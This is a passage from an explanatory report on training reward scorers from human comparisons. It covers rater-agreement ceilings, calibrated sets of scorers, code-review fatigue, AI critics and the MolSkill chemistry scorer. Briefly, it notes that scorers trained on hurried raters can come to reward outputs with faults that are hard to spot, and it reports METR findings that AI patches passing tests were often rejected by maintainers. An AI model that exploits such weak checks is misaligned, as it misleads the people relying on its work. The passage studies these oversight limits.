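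Let p be the share of raters who prefer the more popular output in a pair. A scorer gives each output a fixed number, so it picks the same winner every time. The best it can do is to pick the popular output, and it then matches a randomly chosen rater with probability p. Two randomly chosen raters agree if both pick the popular output or both pick the other one:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose two raters agree on 75% of pairs. If every pair is equally contested, p is the same throughout, and solving the equation gives

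p = (1 + √(2 × 0.75 − 1)) / 2 = 0.854

If two raters agree on 75% of pairs, and the majority is the same size on every pair, the best possible scorer would match a single vote about 85% of the time. But raters would also agree on 75% of pairs if they were unanimous on half of them and evenly split on the rest. The best scorer would then match every vote on the unanimous pairs and half the votes on the others, or 75% overall.

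| Collection | Raters on the popular side | Two raters agree | Best scorer matches a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally contested | 85.4% | 0.854² + 0.146² = 75% | 85.4% |
| Half unanimous, half coin flips | 100% and 50% | (100% + 50%) / 2 = 75% | (100% + 50%) / 2 = 75% |

Every other mixture of pairs with 75% agreement has a ceiling between these two figures. In general, if raters agree at a rate a, the ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. The raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreed 72% of the time, so the ceiling for their summaries was between 72% and 83%. From the agreement rate alone, we can't tell whether a scorer that matched 75% of their votes would be as good as possible or up to eight points short.

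A team can narrow this down by collecting more votes on a sample of pairs, but three votes per pair are not enough, because three raters would be unanimous on 62.5% of pairs in both collections in the table. Ten raters would be unanimous on about 21% of the equally contested pairs and 50% of the mixed collection. By this test, the disagreement about human motion was uneven. Ten raters were unanimous on 82% of questions, but they would have been unanimous on fewer than 60% if the same disagreement had been spread evenly.

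Chemists also agree more about some pairs of molecules than others. For *The use of 2D fingerprint methods*, 143 experts judged whether the two molecules in each of 100 pairs were similar. On 38 pairs, fewer than 10% of the experts said yes, and on 21 pairs, at least 90% did. On the other 41, the share who said yes was in between.

A team might instead measure the average share of votes on the popular side, which estimates the ceiling directly. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports 84% for a set of summaries with seven or eight raters per pair. In HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot answers with three or four raters per pair, the figure was 74%. Small panels inflate this share. Raters choosing at random would average 75% in panels of three, 69% in panels of four and about 65% in panels of seven or eight. The HelpSteer2 figure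 is therefore weak evidence of agreement by itself, and the 84% for summaries is stronger evidence.

Labelling each pair by the majority vote of three raters raises the best accuracy a scorer can reach in some collections. Where every pair is equally contested, the best possible scorer would match 94% of these majority labels, up from 85% of single votes. In the mixed collection it would still match only 75%, because the majority of three coin tosses is no easier to predict than a single toss. A team should therefore find out whether its disagreement is spread evenly across pairs or concentrated in some of them before paying for two extra votes on every pair.

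### Listener agreement as a limit for music software

Researchers have compared software in the MIREX contest with the limit set by disagreement between raters. Each program received a song and returned the songs it ranked most similar from a collection of several thousand. People then scored each match from 0 to 10. Three people scored every match in 2006 but not in other years, so agreement between them can be measured only for that year.

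The listeners agreed poorly, and one person's scores explained only about 16% of the variation in another's. When one person gave a match 9 or more out of 10, the other two gave it an average of 6.54. Flexer took 6.54, or about 65 on the 100-point scale that the contest later used, as the highest average any program could get. The best program reached 64.6 in 2009, and no winner from 2010 to 2014 scored above 59. In *The Problem of Limited Inter-rater Agreement in Modelling Music Similarity*, Flexer and Grill (2016) concluded that software had very likely reached the limit, and that disagreement between listeners would hide any further improvement.

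Flexer and Grill's follow-up weakens that conclusion. The program that won in 2009 also entered every contest from 2010 to 2014. When they pooled its scores over all six contests, its average was about nine points lower than in 2009 and clearly below the limit. They acknowledge that the 2009 result may have been an outlier.

The true maximum may also be higher than 65, which is roughly what a program would score if it picked songs to please one listener and other listeners judged them. A program that picked songs most listeners find similar could do better. Similarly, two raters may agree on 75% of pairs while a scorer that predicts the majority matches 85% of votes. Flexer and Grill's 65 corresponds to the 75%, so music software may have had more room to improve than they thought.

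They also studied a contest in which programs marked where the sections of a piece of music begin. The people who provided the reference answers had a detailed guide, but they agreed less about classical and world music than about popular music and jazz. By 2015 the best program still scored below the ceiling set by human agreement overall, but the gap was no longer statistically significant for classical and world music. A single ceiling for the whole collection would have hidden this difference between genres.

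Flexer and Grill recommend asking more specific questions in future contests. Flexer had also suggested having several people score each match again, so that organisers can measure agreement on the songs they use. These results all concern similarity, and listeners who can't agree on whether two songs sound alike may well disagree even more about which is better.

### What to do with differences of taste

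If repeat questions show lasting differences between raters, and those differences remain after the developers have stated the context, the developers have to decide what the scorer should learn.

The simplest option is to keep only the majority vote on each pair, which Halpern and colleagues say is what typical collections do. The scorer then receives the same label for a three-to-one vote as for a four-to-none vote.

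Developers can instead keep the vote shares and train one scorer to predict them. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 70% share for response A over response B corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85. The predicted share can show that raters disagree about a pair. But developers can't tell from the gap whether everyone finds A slightly better or 70% of people strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B.

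Even if a scorer predicts the spread of votes correctly, a model trained against its score may also fail to preserve that spread. In the exact solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β, a score gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.85/β). If the two outputs started out equally likely, a β of 1 would give a ratio of 70 to 30, matching the votes. With β at 0.1, the model would produce A nearly 4,800 times as often as B, so the minority would almost never get the output it prefers.

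Developers can avoid this by fitting several scorers. They could fit one for each group of raters, such as an age group or people who make similar choices. But people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and small groups provide few comparisons. A scorer for each user would need even more data, or strong assumptions about how users resemble one another. Halpern and colleagues also worry that personal scorers would trap users in echo chambers.

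### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Halpern and colleagues propose using a small set of scorers that together reproduce the raters' disagreement. Each scorer has a weight, and the weights add up to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the scorers that rate A higher equals the share of raters who prefer A. If 70% of raters prefer A, the scorers that rate A higher should have a combined weight of 0.7. The method doesn't require a record of who cast each vote.

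The team measures error as the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares. A single fixed ranking must predict either 0% or 100% for each pair, so its squared error on a pair that splits 70 to 30 is at least 0.3², or 0.09. Two scorers with opposite preferences, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, would have no error on that pair.

The team builds the set one scorer at a time:

1. Collect several votes on every pair and keep the share for each side.
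2. Train a scorer to predict these shares from the difference between its two scores.
3. For each pair, subtract the share that the current set predicts from the share the raters gave. If the first scorer prefers A and 70% of raters did, the remainder is 0.7 − 1, or −0.3.
4. Train another scorer on these remainders. The −0.3 pushes it towards preferring B.
5. Add it to the set and adjust all the weights to make the overall error as small as possible.
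6. Repeat from step 3 until the error on held-back pairs stops falling, or the set reaches a chosen size.

The same weights have to work for every pair, so two scorers are rarely enough. Halpern and colleagues proved that the number needed depends on the error a team will accept and does not grow with the number of raters. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of scorers guaranteed to be enough. They also proved that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The step-by-step procedure is a practical shortcut that may not find the best set.

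The team tested the method on four collections of text, one of which used scores from AI models in place of human votes. Sets of two to four scorers had a lower error on new requests than any single fixed ranking could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six scorers. Beating a fixed ranking is a rather weak test, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry scorer can also predict a 70% share. The set's advantage is that each scorer has its own consistent ranking, which developers can use to train a separate model. They can then show users one output from each model, let users choose a model, or pick one at random according to each scorer's weight in the set.

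The team had each scorer rank 100 answers to each of 50 requests as a substitute for training those models. The rankings differed, most clearly outside the collection of summaries. This suggests the trained models would differ too, but it does not show whether people would like them.

The scorers also may not represent real groups of people. If half the listeners prefer loud music to quiet, and half prefer fast music to slow, the votes on those two questions would be the same whether the fans of loud music like it fast or slow. A calibrated set of scorers could therefore include one that prefers loud, slow music even if no listener does.

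Raters' slips are a more serious problem for the method. If raters press the wrong button 10% of the time, even an obvious choice will split 90 to 10, and a perfectly calibrated set must then give a tenth of its weight to scorers that prefer the worse output. Halpern and colleagues show that a team can remove the scorers that differ most from the population without losing much calibration, which would remove a scorer that was wrong about everything. But the team cannot tell from vote shares alone whether a scorer that differs less reflects a minority taste or accumulated mistakes. It would need to repeat questions to find out, on top of collecting the several votes per pair that the method already requires, and this soon becomes expensive when the raters are expert chemists or programmers.

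### The case for one pooled score and the case against it

Pooling everyone's votes into one score makes the most of scarce data. With 5,000 comparisons, a single scorer can learn from all of them, while ten personal scorers would get only 500 each if the team divided them equally. Rating mistakes tend to cancel out in the pooled score, but a personal scorer may learn them as if they were preferences. A single score is also easier to test and use. For human motion, raters nearly always agreed about what looked natural, so pooling their votes lost little information about individual tastes.

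Sometimes no single score can represent what a group of people prefers. Suppose three equally large groups of listeners rank three melodies:

- Group 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Group 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Group 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

If two-thirds of listeners prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, no single set of scores for A, B and C can match all three majorities. Three scorers with equal weights would reproduce the votes exactly if one ranked the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B.

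Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) avoid scores for this reason in *Towards General Preference Alignment*. They train an image generator to produce images that would win comparisons against those of its previous version. Their method did better than earlier methods based on Bradley-Terry, but unlike standard DPO, it also learned from newly generated images. The improvement therefore doesn't show that circular preferences limited the earlier methods.

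The way a team combines opinions also matters. Lowe objects to passing a list of compounds from chemist to chemist and letting each one strike out what they dislike, because only the safest and most boring structures survive. If ten chemists each rejected a fifth of the list independently, only 11% of it would be left, even though the average compound had the approval of eight of them. Lowe says such a process could lose a drug like metformin, a very successful diabetes treatment whose structure most chemists would find odd. He admits that he would cross it out too if he didn't know what it was. A majority vote would be less wasteful than successive vetoes, but it could still reject an unusual molecule that only a few chemists had learned to value.

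The case for separate scorers is strongest when people don't have to share the output. Two listeners who ask for workout music can each get a different piece, so there is little reason to make either accept the other's taste. A drug project, by contrast, can make only a limited number of molecules, so it has to combine its chemists' opinions somehow. It could still use several scorers to choose a varied list that includes some molecules the chemists disagree about.

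Repeat questions also help a team judge how much it could gain from separate scorers. If raters repeat their own choices 80% of the time but agree with one another only 70% of the time, the ceiling is 80–89% for personal scorers and 70–82% for a pooled one. These ranges overlap, so the gain could be large or negligible. If raters match their own earlier choices no better than they match other people's, personal scorers have no lasting individual tastes to learn.

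## Work too long to judge carefully

A rater may have the taste and skill to judge a long piece of work but lack the time or attention to do it properly. For example, a rater might find the fault in a 2,000-line program and reject it if they had a free afternoon, but approve it if they had ten minutes and a queue of other programs to review. A team can check for this problem by giving some raters much more time with the same outputs and seeing whether their verdicts change.

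Collecting more votes from hurried raters helps little, because they tend to miss the same faults. A scorer trained on their votes can learn to give higher scores to outputs whose faults are hard to spot quickly.

Raters can misjudge long work for several reasons. They tire over a session, so they check later outputs less well than they would have earlier. They also take shortcuts, such as judging a program by its opening or its neat layout, and may do so even when they aren't tired. Some faults appear only when parts of the work interact, so a rater can read every line carefully and still miss them because each part looks right on its own.

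Most of the measurements come from code review, where a programmer checks a colleague's change before it is added to the main program. Researchers can plant faults in a change and count how many reviewers find, which is harder to do with a song.

### Missed faults in larger changes

A common rule of thumb is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at once. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published by AgileConnection, gives this rule and summarises a study of 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco, which ended in May 2006. Reviewers reported far fewer faults per thousand lines when a change was longer than 200 lines. Smart Bear, the company that sold Cisco its review software, did the analysis.

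The drop could mean that reviewers missed more faults, but large changes may also contain fewer faults per line, for instance if they mostly move existing code. The article's advice to stop after about an hour has even weaker support. It comes mainly from dividing 400 lines by a top speed of 400 lines an hour, along with a general remark that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes.

Researchers who plant faults in code know how many there are to find. In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 developers, most of them professionals, review three changes to a text editor. The first had 31 lines to read. The other two, of 233 and 490 lines, followed in random order.

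The team put the same kind of fault, two values in the wrong order, into the small change and the 490-line one. In the small change, one part of the code defined a command that moves a column from one position to another, and another part gave it those positions in reverse. Reviewers caught this fault 76% of the time. The 490-line change had two such faults, and reviewers who saw it before any other large change caught one 36% of the time and the other 32%.

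The reviewers had no time limit. On average they spent 8.5 minutes on the small change and 24 minutes on the 490-line one, which is about 16 seconds a line for the small change and 3 for the large one. Reviewers who spent longer overall also found more faults, roughly one more for every additional 15 minutes. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the large changes overloaded the reviewers or whether the reviewers chose not to make the effort. The answer matters to a team that hires raters, because higher pay might increase their effort but would not increase how much they can hold in memory.

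### Tired, or just stopping sooner

Every reviewer did two large reviews in a row, so the same experiment offers some evidence about fatigue. Reviewers spent 31% less time on the second review (21 minutes, down from 30), but the average number of faults found fell by only 19%, from 3.7 to 3.0. Those who reached the 490-line change last caught the two swapped-value faults 40% and 32% of the time, no worse than those who saw it earlier.

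During a session with a median length of 84 minutes, reviewers seem to have remained able to spot faults but become somewhat less willing to keep looking. Motivation probably played a part, because the time spent fell less among developers who took part one at a time in a quiet room at their company. The results may also overstate how well reviewers do, because another 37 people gave up during one of the large reviews, and those who dropped out had done worse on the small one.

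A rater who labels outputs all day may well tire in ways that would not show in an hour and a half. A team could measure this by scattering outputs with known faults through each session, in random order, and comparing how many the raters catch in the first hour and the last.

### Judging the opening

Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people to review a change of five short files, with one fault in the first file and a different one in the last. About half the group saw these two files swapped.

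One fault was a missed case in a discount rule. Of the 56 people who had it in the first file, 34 found it (61%), compared with 18 of the 50 who had it in the last (36%). The other fault was a missing instruction that made the program charge the wrong shipping cost. It was found by 52% of those who had it in the first file and 43% of those who had it in the last, a smaller difference that could easily be due to chance. The first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1.

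The reviewers may have tired during a single review, or they may habitually give the opening more care. About three-quarters of them did not notice the effect and said that the position of the faults had made no difference to them, much as the stocking shoppers denied that position had affected their choice.

When each rater is more likely than not to miss a fault in long work, a majority vote is even more likely to miss it. If three raters each independently have a 36% chance of finding a fault, a majority will find it only 30% of the time, but at least one will find it 74% of the time. A team should therefore ask raters to report specific faults and check each report, because in a vote, two raters who missed a fault can outvote the one who found it. The team could also have each rater start at a different file.

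Reviewers pay less attention to each file when a code change includes more files. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 proposed changes from 182 software projects and found that each extra file lowered the odds of any one file receiving a comment by 8.7%. At that rate, ten extra files would cut the odds by about 60%. But comments are only a rough sign of attention, because reviewers may comment on style and miss a bug, or read a file closely and have nothing to say.

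### Faults between the parts

Software researchers call a fault delocalised if finding it requires knowledge of several parts of the code. The swapped values are an example, since both the definition and the call look fine alone. Baum and colleagues' averages allow a comparison with faults that a reviewer can see in one place:

| Lines to read | Faults visible in one place, share found | Faults between parts, share found |
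|---|---|---|
| 31 | 50% (of 2) | 76% (of 1) |
| 233 | 41% (of 7) | 21% (of 3) |
| 490 | 35% (of 7) | 35% (of 2) |

In the small change, reviewers found the delocalised fault more often than the other faults, because they could see most of the change at once and had little to remember. In the larger changes, their detection rate fell much further for delocalised faults than for the others. There were only six delocalised faults in all, so some of the difference may come from how hard each one was to find.

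The team also gave 45 of the reviewers a memory test, in which they had to remember letters while doing sums. Reviewers with better scores tended to find more delocalised faults (a correlation of 0.24), but scores were unrelated to how many other faults they found. This suggests that effort alone does not explain who finds delocalised faults.

The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the code. A program with seven parts has 21 pairs that could interact, while one with 70 parts has 2,415. Most pairs won't interact, but a reviewer has to work out which ones do.

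### Careful reviews of short patches

A March 2026 study by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, shows what experts reject when the work is short enough to review carefully. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software. For each problem, an AI agent writes a patch, a change intended to fix it, and an automated grader runs tests on the patch. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into such projects, reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, or added to the main program. METR did not tell them which were which.

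The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR took this as a measure of how much such decisions vary, and divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. Patches that failed the tests counted as rejected. On average, the adjusted score was about 24 percentage points below the share of patches that passed the tests, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

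The adjustment assumes that a good AI patch has the same chance of an unlucky rejection as a good human one. It also rests on only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty from that small sample. By a standard calculation, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be from 55% to 81%, which would move the 50% in the example to between 42% and 62%. Maintainers may also have recognised some human patches and accepted them for that reason, which would make the gap look too large.

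The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied between the five models, which date from June 2024 to September 2025:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), but more of its passing patches turned out not to work properly.
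- With Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), many patches that would once have failed the tests had only quality problems.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) mainly improved on quality, where GPT-5 (August 2025) was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

Developers have released much stronger agents since. METR also says its results do not show a fundamental limit on what the models it tested could do, because each got one attempt and no feedback, and better prompting could probably fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked on old problems from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, without the automated checks they normally use. The gap ranged from 18 points in one project to 43 in another.

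The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, less than the smallest change in Baum and colleagues' experiment. The study therefore shows that experts and tests can disagree about a patch short enough to read in full, but it is not evidence about long code. The maintainers' acceptance rate showed no trend over successive rounds of reviewing, so there was no sign they became harsher or more lenient.

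### Evidence from longer changes

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covered much larger changes, whose human-written versions averaged more than 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged as they stood.

Eleven of those 15 had failed the tests. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three were poorly documented, and one did not do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, compared with the 1.3 hours people had taken to do the original tasks.

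Length may not explain the difference between "about half" for short patches and "none" for long ones. Even if half of all such long patches were good enough, four in a row would fail about 6% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the code, scored no human patches as a baseline, and insisted on tests, which METR told the maintainers in the later study to ignore.

METR had hoped to explain why AI tools slowed experienced developers down in early 2025. METR (2026) reports that newer models appear to speed these developers up, which is another reason not to apply the older results to current agents.

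Larger studies look at what happens to agents' work in real projects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes one in which larger changes were less likely to be merged, whichever agent had written them. Some large changes may fail because nobody finds the time to read them, rather than because reviewers find more wrong with them. In another study the paper describes, the main reasons for rejection included reviewers abandoning the change, duplicates and failed tests. In a third, most rejected changes had no comments on individual lines.

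Agents do not yet seem to propose unusually sprawling changes. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), their changes touch slightly fewer files than people's do, a negligible difference. The total amount to check is growing, though. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 7,524 changes to OpenAI's public Codex project up to June 2026. On a small but rising share of working days, a contributor produced what would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. (Epoch AI used three AI models to estimate these times.)

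### Letting raters run the program

A rater who can run a program can see what it does instead of having to imagine it. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a public website where raters can do this. A user asks for a program, such as a game or a web page, and two unnamed AI models each write one. The site runs both and shows the results at the same time, so the faster model gains no advantage. The user can click through the programs, edit the code and run it again before choosing a winner, a tie or "both bad".

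The site opened in February 2025 with ten models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all since surpassed. It collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months. The team kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which the code ran.

Zhuo and colleagues argue, citing earlier studies, that people often misjudge code they have only read. In their own test, they prompted general-purpose AI models to predict the users' votes. For 13 of the 15 models, accuracy rose when the model also received the programs' output, such as screenshots. GPT-4o, for example, went from 55% to 64%. The other two models became less accurate, one falling from 57% to 47%.

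This is weaker support than it looks, because the users had seen the programs run before they voted. A judge with the same information should predict their votes better whether or not those votes were right. A direct test would have one group of people read the code and another run it, then compare both groups' verdicts with the results of a thorough check.

Running a program is most useful for finding faults that show on the screen. It helped the judges most on diagrams and games, and less on problem-solving tasks. A web page can look good and still leak its users' passwords, and trying a few inputs doesn't show that a program works on the rest. A formal proof can cover every input, but only for properties that somebody has stated precisely. Running the program could also lead raters to judge only what appears on the screen and stop reading the code.

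### Splitting the work

Reviewers find more faults in small code changes, so an obvious remedy is to divide large ones. This is safest when a change combines unrelated pieces of work, because few faults can arise from how the pieces interact. Baum and colleagues cite a user study in which people understood the code better when such changes were split.

Dividing work whose parts depend on each other is riskier, because somebody still has to judge how the parts fit together. If one rater checks the code that defines a command and another checks the code that uses it, neither may notice that the values are in the wrong order. Similarly, each section of a long piece of music might sound fine on its own even though the second repeat of the chorus comes too soon.

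Rahman and colleagues found that files from changes of about ten files were the least likely to need a bug fix soon afterwards. The rate was higher for changes of two or three files and for those of more than 20. They suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. But they counted a file as faulty if the next change to it included a commit with a word such as "fix" or "error" in its description, and 57% of files met that test. The result is a reason to be cautious about splitting work into very small pieces, but it isn't enough to recommend changes of ten files.

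A less drastic option is to keep the work whole but put related parts next to each other. Baum and colleagues also tested this. In one comparison, 18 reviewers found a median of 8.7 faults an hour with a good order and 5.5 with a bad one. That difference could be due to chance, and their other comparisons showed no consistent benefit.

### AI critics that point to faults

An AI critic can review the work first and point out possible problems to the rater. In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques of code from ChatGPT. Part of its training used programs with bugs that contractors had inserted. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

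A critic can help reviewers without writing anything, by changing the order in which they see the work. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model moved the files most likely to need attention to the top of the list. The 29 expert reviewers left 23% more comments than with the usual alphabetical order, and became somewhat better at identifying the files with problems. The method helps because reviewers favour what comes first, but for the same reason they are more likely to miss a fault in a file the model ranks last.

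More recent critics can investigate as well as read. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to the benchmark METR used, that looked for faults in the tasks, such as unclear instructions or unfair tests. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. AI agents then inspected the files, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken.

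The main objection to such help is that it can steer the rater. Someone who receives a list of three faults may check those three and stop. They may also trust a clean report on code they have barely read, and a critic built from the same model as the author may overlook the same faults. OpenAI guarded against some of this by having the engineers form their own view before they saw the AI's analysis. The engineers agreed with 74% of the categories the agents had chosen, but they were more than twice as likely as the agents to name tests that check too little as the main problem. If they had seen the analysis first, they might have missed some of these cases. The engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so they could not correct anything it had missed in them.

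Studies of ordinary code review give the objection only limited support. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment in which reviewers saw an existing comment about one bug. The researchers expected the reviewers to look for more bugs of that type and overlook others. Instead, the comment reminded the reviewers of a type of bug they did not usually look for, and they did not miss more bugs of other types.

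The Cisco reviews are harder to interpret. In about 15% of them, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and those reviews turned up hardly any faults. Either the authors had found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had led the reviewers to check only what the author mentioned. Smart Bear's staff read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the program. But they could not count the faults that everyone had missed.

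A team could test an AI critic more directly by planting a fault that the critic overlooks. Some raters would get the critic's report, and others would work alone for the same length of time. If the raters with the report found the planted fault less often, the critic would be drawing their attention away from that fault, even if the report helped them find more faults overall.

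## Learning a score from comparisons

Raters who can't state a rule or use a ten-point scale consistently can often still say which of two outputs is better. Scales are difficult partly because of anchoring, where people who are unsure of a number start from some reference value and adjust it. If one chemist gives the first molecule a 7 and another gives it a 4, their later scores may stay near those numbers. Ratings also drift. After fifty poor molecules, an ordinary one may get an 8 when it would have got a 5 an hour earlier. In a comparison, the rater doesn't need a number and judges both molecules in the same frame of mind.

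Choung and colleagues, who built the MolSkill scorer, partly blame anchoring for the low agreement in earlier studies. In one of those studies, at the drug company Merck, chemists rated the complexity of molecules, and the researchers needed many ratings of each molecule to get a reliable average. Choung's chemists compared molecules instead and agreed with each other more. But the earlier studies asked different questions, so the switch to comparisons may not explain all of the improvement.

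Two ratings show which output a rater prefers and how highly they rate each one, while a comparison shows only the preference. Comparisons are therefore better only if they are less noisy by enough to make up for the lost detail. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports that in experiments on a variety of tasks, ratings often had significantly more noise per answer. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) works out how much less noise comparisons need, for a simple model with bell-shaped errors. This amount depends on the noise in each format and on how widely the true scores can spread, but once raters have given enough answers, it does not depend on the number of items. A team could therefore choose a format by running a small pilot in which raters answer some questions of each kind twice.

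### Thurstone's law

The psychologist Louis Thurstone explained how to turn comparisons into a scale in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). His examples included handwriting samples and children's drawings. He started from the fact that people contradict themselves. The same handwriting strikes a person as slightly better on one occasion and slightly worse on another, and these impressions form a bell curve around a usual value. When someone compares two samples, the one that makes the better impression at that moment wins. The distance between the usual values is

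S_A − S_B = z × √(d_A² + d_B² − 2r·d_A·d_B)

where S is a sample's usual value, d is the spread of its impressions, and r is the correlation between the two impressions. The number z comes from the share of votes for A, using a table of the bell curve. It is 0 for 50% of votes, 0.67 for 75% and 1.28 for 90%.

In the simplest version, every sample has the same spread and r is zero, so the distance is 1.41 × d × z. The Bradley-Terry model replaces the bell curve with a slightly different one and gives similar results.

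The correlation r helps to explain why comparisons can be less noisy than ratings. A rater in a generous mood sees both samples as better than usual, so much of the mood's effect cancels out when the two are compared. If both impressions have a spread of d and r is 0.5, the difference between them also has a spread of d, rather than the 1.41d it would have if r were 0. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which an unusually fine sample makes the one beside it look worse. He expected this effect to be slight for complicated things such as handwriting.

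In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone applied the idea to opinions about crime. He asked 266 students to underline the more serious offence in each of the 171 possible pairs of 19 offences. In his example with three crimes, 90% of people think A is worse than B, and 55% think B is worse than C. The distance from A to B is then about ten times the distance from B to C (1.28 against 0.13). The two distances add up to 1.41, so about 92% should think A is worse than C.

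The students' votes fitted a single scale fairly well. For example, the scale implied that 83% would call seduction, which was then an offence, worse than forgery, and 82% did. For other pairs, the scale was off by as much as 8 or 9 percentage points. The scale was fitted to the votes on every pair, so these figures show how well a single scale can summarise those votes, not how well it would predict new ones.

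*Three Psychophysical Laws* points out that vote shares show how similar people's judgments are, but cannot show that those judgments are correct when there is nothing objective to check them against. Thurstone did not claim that the students were right about the offences.

### What a comparison leaves out

A single vote for A over B looks the same whether A is slightly better or far better. Thurstone estimated the distance between two items from how often people disagreed about them, but disagreement doesn't always reflect how much people care. If people vote on which of two similar greys is lighter and everyone can just barely tell, the lighter one gets 100% of the votes and the formula gives an infinite distance. With one vote per pair, a scorer can estimate distances only by combining votes on similar outputs.

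Comparisons also cannot show that both outputs are bad. Thurstone's scale shows that arson is worse than vagrancy, but not whether either deserves punishment. A developer who needs to know whether an output is acceptable has to ask people separately or let them answer "both bad".

The third thing a comparison leaves out is the reason for the choice. *Feedback Descent* (2025) tested how much a written reason attached to each comparison can help a program that improves molecules step by step. The goal was a good docking score, a computed estimate of how tightly a molecule would bind to a protein. When the researchers shuffled the reasons so that they were attached to the wrong pairs, the program did worse than one that got no feedback and just generated many molecules and kept the best. The reasons concerned a computed score, so the test doesn't show that chemists' own explanations would help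 as much. Those explanations can also be wrong, as Kutchukian and colleagues found when they compared chemists' stated criteria with their choices.

### Building MolSkill

MolSkill shows what a team has to decide when it applies Thurstone's idea to expert taste. Choung and colleagues recruited 35 Novartis chemists from several sites and levels of seniority. They asked the chemists to imagine an early computer search for a new oral drug and choose which of two molecules to follow up. They deliberately kept the question vague to get quick gut reactions. One chemist might choose the molecule that looked more like a drug, and another the one that would be easier to make.

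**Checking for a signal.** Before collecting data in bulk, the team ran two trial rounds, with 9 and 14 chemists. Everyone in a round judged the same 200 pairs, and 20 of these appeared again in a different order and position. Agreement between chemists, measured by Fleiss kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. Kappa for chemists' own repeated answers was about 0.6. If chance agreement is 50%, these values mean that two chemists agreed on 66–70% of pairs and that chemists repeated about 80% of their own choices. None of them clearly favoured the left or right side of the screen.

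The team decided this was enough agreement to learn from. In the main study, it showed each pair to only one chemist and treated all the answers as if they came from a single person. This let more than 5,000 answers cover as many different pairs, compared with about 1,700 if three chemists had judged each pair.

**Fitting the score.** A neural network received a description of each molecule, made up of counts of small structural pieces and some calculated properties. It gave each molecule a score, which the team fitted to the chemists' choices as in the Bradley-Terry model. A small penalty on large scores kept them centred on zero. (MolSkill gives preferred molecules lower scores, but only the direction differs from other scorers.)

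**Choosing pairs to compare.** The first 1,000 pairs combined molecules from different structural groups. After every 1,000 answers, the program sampled a large number of new pairs and picked those with the most uncertain predictions. It measured uncertainty by making 100 predictions for each pair, each with a random fifth of the network's units switched off. If the predicted gap between the two molecules varied a lot, the model had not learned enough about them, so an answer would be useful. Each batch included at most one comparison between any two structural groups, to avoid repeatedly comparing the same kinds of molecule.

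This method can distinguish a tie from a pair the model has learned too little about. If the model has learned enough about two molecules and rates them equally, the predicted difference between them stays near zero in all 100 predictions, which gives the program no reason to select that pair. A simpler rule that picks every pair with a predicted chance near 50% would spend chemists' time on ties. The MolSkill data cannot show how much the method helped, because the program chose every later batch this way.

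### How well the score works

The team measured accuracy by AUROC, which here is the probability that the model favors the first molecule more strongly in a pair where the chemist chose it than in a pair where the chemist chose the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On held-out answers, AUROC rose from 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to just over 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising when the study ended.

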